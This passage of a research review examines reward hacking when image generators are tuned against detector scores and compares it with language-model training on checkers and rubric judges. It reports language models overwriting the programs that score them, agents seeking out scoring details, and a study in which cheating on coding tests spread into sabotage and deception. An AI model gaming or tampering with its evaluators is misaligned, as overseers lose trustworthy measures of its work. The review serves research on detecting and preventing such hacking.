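Flow-GRPO's training raised its detector score, S, from 0.63 to 0.95. Suppose, with invented error rates, that the share of passed images that are actually wrong, f, rose from 0.03 to 0.08, and the share of failed images that are actually correct, m, rose from 0.2 to 0.5. The true success rate would then be 0.63 × 0.97 + 0.37 × 0.2, or about 0.69, before training and 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.90, after it. This would be a shortfall, because the generator improved by about 21 points while its detector score rose by 32.

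| | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy pass rate | 63 | 95 |
| True rate | 69 | 90 |
| Scorer agrees with raters | 91 | 90 |
| Wrong images that pass | 6 | 75 |

In this example, the scorer agrees with people about 90% of the time both before and after training, but the share of wrong images it passes rises from one in seventeen to three in four. A validation study that reported only overall agreement would miss this change, because when most images are right, even a scorer that passes everything agrees with people most of the time. Ghosh and colleagues found a harmless example of this problem in 2023. On single-object prompts, their scorer agreed with raters 95% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was about zero because nearly all the images were correct.

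Researchers have to measure f and m again on the tuned model's images. Using the old values would give a true rate of 0.93 and a gain of 25 points, about 3 too many. Even with an unchanged scorer, both values shift as the generator improves. For the scorer that fails 10% of correct images and passes 10% of wrong ones, m rises from 21% to 50% as a generator goes from 70% right to 90% right, because a smaller share of the failed images are actually wrong. Meanwhile, f falls from 4.5% to 1.2%, because there are fewer wrong images to pass. If f rises while the generator improves, the scorer has therefore become more likely to pass the generator's wrong images.

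Wrong passes affect the tuned generator's true rate far more than m does. An extra percentage point of wrong passes lowers the true rate by 0.95 points, while an extra point of m raises it by only 0.05. With m at 0.5, the gain would disappear if about 30% of the passed images were wrong.

The human study in *GenOlympiad* provides the data to calculate both rates. People rejected 4 of the 178 answers that the automatic judge had passed, so f was 2.2%, and accepted 13 of the 187 it had failed, so m was 7.0%. These figures describe that judge on those five generators and would not carry over to a generator trained to satisfy the judge.

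### A rating protocol

A study of this kind would give the original and tuned generators the same unseen prompts and sampling settings. The researchers would mix the images and hide each one's source and the detector's result from the raters. Raters may still guess the source if one generator no longer produces backgrounds. Adding images from a third generator would make guessing harder.

Every rater would answer the same yes/no questions for both generators, except on counts. There, "how many giraffes are there?" is a better question than "are there four giraffes?", which suggests the answer. A script can then compare the rater's count with the prompt. The instructions also need a clear rule for malformed objects, because a tuned generator may produce more blurs that could pass for a giraffe, and each rater would otherwise have to decide whether to count them.

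Having three raters per image matters most for the passed images, where mistakes are rare. Suppose 2% of passes are wrong, and each rater misjudges 5% of the correct passes and 5% of the wrong ones. A single rater would report 6.8% wrong passes, more than three times the true share. The majority of three independent raters would report 2.7%.

Image quality needs a separate comparison, and Mun and colleagues offer a good model for it. Their 25 volunteers saw pairs of images in random left-right order without knowing which methods produced them. The volunteers first chose the image with better visual quality, ignoring the prompt, and then the one that matched the prompt better, with ties allowed on both questions. Each pair appeared in three rating sessions, and the analysis treated ratings for the same prompt as related rather than independent.

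The results also show why people should rate images for the prompts on which the proxy improved. *EPIC* raised its generator's automatic GenEval 2 score from 34 to 71. But the volunteers rated images for different prompts, from DrawBench, and preferred the generator's images for prompt match only 54% of the time (interval 50% to 58%). The automatic score may exaggerate the improvement, or DrawBench may leave less to correct. Human ratings of the GenEval 2 images would help distinguish these explanations.

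How many images are enough depends on what one wants to detect. The standard error of a share p measured on n independent images is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the invented example, in percentage points:

| Quantity | Standard error, 200 images | Standard error, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong passes before training (3%) | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Wrong passes after training (8%) | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| True rate before training (69%) | 3.3 | 1.5 |
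| True rate after training (90%) | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| True gain (21 points) | 3.9 | 1.8 |

The first two rows need 200 or 1,000 passed images, and the others need a random sample from each generator. With 200 images per generator, a study could distinguish a true gain of 21 points from the 32 points measured by the proxy. It could barely distinguish a wrong-pass rate of 8% from one of 3%, because the standard error of that difference is 2.3 points. With 1,000 passed images from each generator, the standard error falls to 1.0 point.

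Images generated from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so they give less information than the same number of images from different prompts. GenEval has only 553 prompts, so a sample of 1,000 different prompts would need new ones from the same templates. The pass rate S takes no human time, so it is worth computing from far more images. Li and colleagues estimate that a GenEval 2 score based on one image per prompt has a random error of 1.3 points for SD3.5-M and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. Using four images per prompt halves this error.

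### What the ratings would cost

In the 2023 study, raters took one to two minutes to answer the full set of questions about an image. The 6,000 annotations cost $3,600 including fees, or 60 cents each. Having three people rate 1,000 images from each of two generators also takes 6,000 annotations, so it would cost about the same and take 100 to 200 hours. With 200 images per generator, it would cost about $720 and take 20 to 40 hours. If raters only had to count one kind of animal, and this took 15 seconds per image, the larger study would take about 25 hours, not including the quality comparison.

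At these prices, it is cheap to have people rate images from the start and end of a training run. A gold curve like the one Gao and colleagues plotted costs more. If three people rate each of 200 images from 20 saved versions of the generator, a single run needs 12,000 annotations, which cost $7,200. Comparing several rewards and penalties this way would soon cost tens of thousands of dollars, which is why automatic gold scores are appealing for the points in between.

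Existing human tests of tuned generators cover parts of this protocol. DreamSync's raters answered detailed questions before and after training, but the generator was trained using filtered images and a question-answering judge, not GenEval's detector. GRPO-Guard's raters compared two tuned generators with each other and never saw the untrained one. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* comes closest. People marked individual images as correct, and the detector passed more of the correct ones from the trained generator. This measures how often the detector passes correct images. None of these tests used human ratings to measure the share of passed images that are wrong, on the same generator before and after it trained on the detector's score.

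## How the setting differs from language-model training

Researchers disagree about whether a detector's score is "verifiable" when it measures something anyone can check, such as the number of giraffes in a picture. In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues list GenEval's score under "verifiable rewards" and PickScore under "model-based rewards". Hong and colleagues call image rewards "often non-verifiable imperfect proxies" and contrast them with text, where answers can be tested for correctness. In GARDO, He and colleagues draw the same contrast with maths solutions and compiled code. Four people worked on both Flow-GRPO and GARDO, including Flow-GRPO's first author, so the disagreement is probably more about what "verifiable" means than about the facts.

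In language-model training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned preference model with a program. The program compares the language model's final answer to a maths problem with a reference answer, or runs the language model's code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the errors such programs make.

GenEval's scorer ends in a program of this kind, which compares the list of detections with the prompt and gives the same result on every rerun. A simple program can find a maths answer such as "12" in a language model's text, but the number of giraffes in a picture isn't written in the pixels, so a neural network, Mask2Former, has to estimate it. The program therefore checks only Mask2Former's detections, which can differ from what the picture shows, and it doesn't assess how well the picture is drawn.

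Liu and colleagues are therefore right that the reward, unlike PickScore, is based on a question with a definite answer, but as the other two groups point out, training never checks whether the detector's output is correct.

Even a formal proof leaves a gap like this. Gupta and Joshi point out that the proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. They cite an audit of five proof benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including statements with no real content and others that nobody could prove.

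### Four kinds of reward side by side

| | Compositional images | Learned preference | Checkable answers | Model-graded rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the reward sees | Detected objects, or answers to questions about the image | The whole answer, reduced to one number | The final answer or the test results | The answer, one criterion at a time |
| What it omits | Anatomy, background, variety | Errors that raters overlook | The reasoning, and any case without a test | Faults that no criterion mentions |
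| Who can check | Almost anyone, in seconds | Raters, but slowly if the answer is long | People who can solve the problem or read the code | Often only experts |
| How hacks look | Smeared backgrounds, numbers written on the picture | Answers that score well and read badly | Wrong programs that pass, guesses in place of a method | Long, templated answers that touch on every criterion |
| Independent test | Human counts, a different detector | New human comparisons | More tests, new problems | Stronger judges, judges without the rubric, experts |

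Image and language training differ least when the reward comes from a model of human preferences. PickScore and language reward models both learn from people's choices between two outputs, and both can give inaccurate scores to outputs unlike those in their training data. Gao and colleagues measured the consequences of such errors for text. Raters' own mistakes are harder to notice in text than in images, though. A rater who prefers the more confident of two medical answers may never find out that it was wrong, and the preference model then learns the rater's mistake.

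For research, the most important difference is that anyone can usually check an image, while checking a language model's answer can require an expert. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of leading language models as the reference for evaluating medical and science answers. The panel members agreed with human experts at a macro-F1 of about 80 out of 100, where macro-F1 is an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to criteria that are met and criteria that aren't. Experts agree with one another about as well, but that still leaves plenty of room for dispute. When a detector and a person disagree about the number of giraffes in a picture, a second look usually settles it.

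### A wrong detection and a faulty test case

Suppose a prompt asks for four giraffes and GenEval's detector counts a tawny blur as the fourth. The nearest equivalent in coding is a set of tests that passes a wrong program because no test covers the case where it fails. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calls this a silent false positive, meaning that the checker accepts a wrong output. Neither a coding model nor an image generator needs to see the checker's code to exploit such an error. If either occasionally produces a wrong output that the checker accepts, training will make that output more frequent.

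Checkers for maths answers mostly err in the other direction, by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements in which at least 99% of accepted answers were right, but the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of the correct answers in maths and 35% to 58% in general science. For example, a checker might reject "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2". *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) also finds that rule-based checkers reject correct answers, while language-model judges give credit for wrong ones.

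Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, tend to accept wrong programs. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected, although only about half of those programs were wrong. GenEval's scorer has been more like a maths checker in rejecting correct answers. It failed many correct images from newer generators, though those generators had not been trained on its score.

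The effect of such errors depends on whether they are random. Let ρ₊ be the share of wrong outputs that a checker passes, and ρ₋ the share of right outputs that it fails. With random errors, a right output earns on average

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

more than a wrong one. If both error rates are 10%, J is 0.8, so the training signal is a fifth weaker but still points the right way. In one of the surveyed experiments, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves J at 0.2. The language model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so not every model is this tolerant.

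Errors that a model can trigger at will are far more harmful. In one test with arithmetic tasks, researchers planted an error in the checker so that it rewarded answers containing the word "python". The trained model got 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The loss of accuracy followed how much the trigger raised the expected reward, multiplied by how often the model used it before training.

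If this rule holds for images, a small, common advantage can be more dangerous than a large, rare one. Suppose that 20% of a generator's pictures have a plain background, which raises the pass rate by 5 points, and that 0.1% have the requested number written on them, which raises it by 80 points. Multiplying frequency by advantage gives 0.01 and 0.0008, so training should strip the backgrounds before the generator learns to write numbers. Researchers could test the rule by adding a deliberate error to a detector reward, such as a bonus for any image with a red border, and varying how often the untrained generator draws red borders.

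Models don't exploit every gap in a reward. Gupta and Joshi report that incomplete MBPP tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, while accuracy on held-out tests hardly changed instead of falling. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) stresses that errors of this kind persist on particular tasks rather than occurring at random, much as a detector may keep confusing the same two kinds of object.

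A checker can also reward the wrong thing without making any mistakes. In one set of logic puzzles, models had to find a rule that sorted examples into groups, but the checker tested only whether each example ended up in the right group. After training, one model listed the examples one by one on up to 74% of the hard puzzles instead of finding the rule. An image generator fails in the same way when it draws the correct number of giraffes, four, but leaves the background bare.

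The contrast between verifiable text and unverifiable images is therefore overstated, but in practice tests are easier to fix than detectors. A programmer who finds a gap in a set of tests can add the missing case. In the MBPP study, repairing the 18 worst test sets removed about half of the wrong passes. A detector's mistake about a tawny blur has no single cause like a missing test, and retraining the detector to fix it may introduce new mistakes.

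### Rubrics, the closest relative

A rubric is a list of criteria for answers to one prompt, such as "advises seeing a doctor if the fever lasts". A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met. TIFA and GenEval 2 score images in nearly the same way, but use questions instead of criteria. A rubric reward can therefore fail in the same ways as an image reward, because the judge gives a wrong verdict or the rubric omits a criterion.

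Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured the two problems separately in May 2026. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science prompts. In each run, the reward came from a single judge, either the weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same answers on the same criteria, for evaluation only. The panel isn't fully independent of the training judges, because OpenAI made both judges and GPT-5.4.

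Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. These figures are probably too low, because a wrong mark isn't counted if even one lenient panel member accepts it.

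The share of newly accepted criteria that the judge gets wrong can rise even if the model exploits the judge no more often than before. Suppose the judge newly accepts 100 criteria early in training and is wrong about 39 of them. Later it newly accepts only 60 and is again wrong about 39. The share has risen from 39% to 65% only because real progress has slowed, from 61 criteria to 21.

Results are easier to interpret on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

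Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. An image judge makes this mistake if it passes an image for the prompt "a brown giraffe and a red bench" when only the giraffe has the right colour. In another 35%, the judge credited the answer with something it never stated, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related topic or concept in place of the exact claim.

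The stronger judge did not make up for missing criteria. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness, 0.9 for factual correctness and 1.0 for overall quality. If the ratings without the rubric represent the true objective, this run meets the formal definition of hacking, even though its judge usually judged the criteria correctly.

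The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards an answer for including something. During training, the share of these criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of criteria about errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this is a correlation and that they did not test it by changing the rubrics' weights.

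When a reward leaves out some criteria, language models write longer answers with more claims, while image generators produce barer pictures. An extra paragraph may happen to satisfy another criterion in the reward, but extra scenery can't raise an object detector's score and may interfere with detection. A researcher who looked only for long answers or only for empty backgrounds would miss that both result from missing criteria.

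Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, followed the decline in more detail. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps they had both it and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the model's answers to prompts from other benchmarks. On a hard version of HealthBench, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%, and the gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 points. On science prompts, the gold score fell by 22 points from its peak. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, GPT-4o-mini marked 40.4% of the medical criteria and 37.3% of the science criteria as met when the gold judge disagreed.

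The falling gold score is better evidence of hacking than the widening gap. A judge with constant error rates gives an average score of ρ₊ + J × the true score. If J is positive, this score rises and falls with the true score. Constant errors could therefore widen the gap, but they could not make one judge's score fall while the other's rises.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the gold judge's errors might also have changed as the answers changed. Hacking is the more likely explanation, because late in training the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science prompt reached the length limit.

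Their remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, using the same part for all the answers in a group. Suppose two answers are each 4 points ahead of their group's average, one because of a single criterion worth 4 points and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion is dropped with probability one half, both answers still lead by 2 points on average. But the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second, so the signal favouring the first is less reliable. This should make the model slower to learn tricks that depend on one criterion, such as a template that makes every answer look well organised.

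Leaving out about half of the criteria raised the average gold score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical prompts and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science prompts. The peak scores changed less, so the method mainly reduced the later decline. Each setting had only one run. The same approach would work with image rewards based on many questions, but dropping questions at random can't supply one that is missing, such as a question about the giraffe's legs.

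The two studies are not fully independent. Scale AI was involved in both, and both used GPT-4o-mini as a training judge and took rubrics from the same collection. Their gold judges may also share errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language-model judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges. If the average correlation between judges explains this, that correlation is about 0.44, and a panel of three would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent judges.

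Short training runs may miss some of these failures. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a test setup that plants known biases in a rubric judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment of this kind in which models began to exploit six of eight planted biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

### Models that answer questions about images

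Vision-language models serve as judges for image generators, but researchers also train them with rewards. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions paired with images and refuse risky ones. A much larger model from the same family, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged which responses were reward hacking.

The simplest reward checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. The hacking rate was 42.6% for the 2-billion-parameter model and 18.3% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Even the larger model's responses were worse than before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons. Adding a check for keywords from a reference answer lowered the hacking rates to 25.5% and 11.9%.

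Yao and colleagues then added a reward for mentioning visual evidence, again using keywords. This raised the hacking rate at all four model sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 points. A model could earn the reward by naming things that might be in the picture, even if it had not identified them correctly. The writing above the turtles also earned reward through false words, but those words were in the picture instead of in a response about it.

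For chart questions, a vision-language model checked the evidence instead, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that extra visual information helps only if the check is reliable. That is plausible, but the task changed along with the checker. Qwen3-VL-235B was also both the training judge and the final judge in the chart experiment, so part of the improvement may reflect a better fit to that judge. The study had no human ratings.

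Adding another question to an image generator's reward isn't automatically a safeguard. If the judge can't reliably detect whether a dog is wet, rewarding the generator based on the judge's answer may train it to draw shiny dogs instead of wet ones.

### What image generators cannot show

Image generators don't reason about how their pictures earn rewards. A diffusion model takes many steps to make a picture, but none of them gathers information or changes anything besides the picture. Some versions of Janus-Pro write a plan first, but the plan only describes the scene. A generator that writes "sixx" above eight turtles is producing a pattern that training made more common by rewarding it. Nothing suggests that the generator represents the number as false or the judge as something to deceive.

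Language models can write and run code, which sometimes lets them tamper with their evaluators. Image generators can't do this because they only output pictures. In some of the experiments that Gupta and Joshi survey, the model could overwrite the program that evaluated its work. One model's early attempts to do so failed and it returned to ordinary solutions, but later attempts succeeded. By the end it was hacking the evaluator 99.9% of the time and solving only 1.2% of the problems. In another experiment, only two of eight models learned to overwrite their tests without first being trained on examples of hacking.

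Language-model agents have also looked for information about how their work would be scored. An image generator cannot search for such information, so even a perfect understanding of image rewards would not reveal when an agent starts to do this. According to Gupta and Joshi, language-model researchers have examined the checkers used for long agent tasks but have not yet followed how errors in those checkers affect training.

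Reward hacking in language models can also spread to other behaviour. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave Claude models knowledge of specific ways to pass coding tests without solving the problem, such as ending the program early with a signal that reports success, and then rewarded them for passing. The models learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage and deception. Because the researchers supplied the tricks, the experiment doesn't show how often models would discover them unaided.

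There is no known equivalent in image generators. Damage can spread from one kind of prompt to another, as it did when a generator trained only to render text in images lost most of its ability to place and count objects. But that was a loss of skill, and a model that only makes pictures has no code to sabotage. Studies of image generators could therefore find no such side effects from hacking because the models have no way to show them.

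### What should carry over

The simpler findings are likely to carry over to language models, because GRPO works the same way on images and on text answers. It reinforces a false positive as strongly as a real success with the same reward. The KL penalty also serves the same purpose in both settings and leads to the same formula for the best possible policy.

The most useful similarity between the two settings is that rewards leave out many possible flaws, because designers find it easier to list what an output should contain than everything that could be wrong with it. This is true of both a medical rubric for a language model and a prompt asking an image generator for four giraffes, and a more accurate judge doesn't fix it in either case.

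Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, offer some direct evidence on whether detection methods transfer between fields. They looked for hacking in 15 reinforcement-learning environments and four language tasks. Tracking the correlation between proxy and true scores worked in both fields without changes. Another test, which alters an output's form to see whether the score changes when it shouldn't, had to be adapted to each field. It would probably need adapting for images too, where it might change the lighting or style but keep the number of giraffes the same. This is a prediction, because the study did not include image generators.

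Exact numbers are much less likely to transfer. A penalty of 0.04 preserved image quality in Flow-GRPO, but a language model may need a different penalty because the reward scales and the distances from the starting model differ. The evidence within language-model research is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

Language-model research also shows why some improvements may have little to do with the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a maths benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from two other families improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Training may have amplified habits the Qwen model already had, or the model may have seen the benchmark's problems before. The result strengthens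 the case for running the random-reward control that Flow-GRPO lacks.
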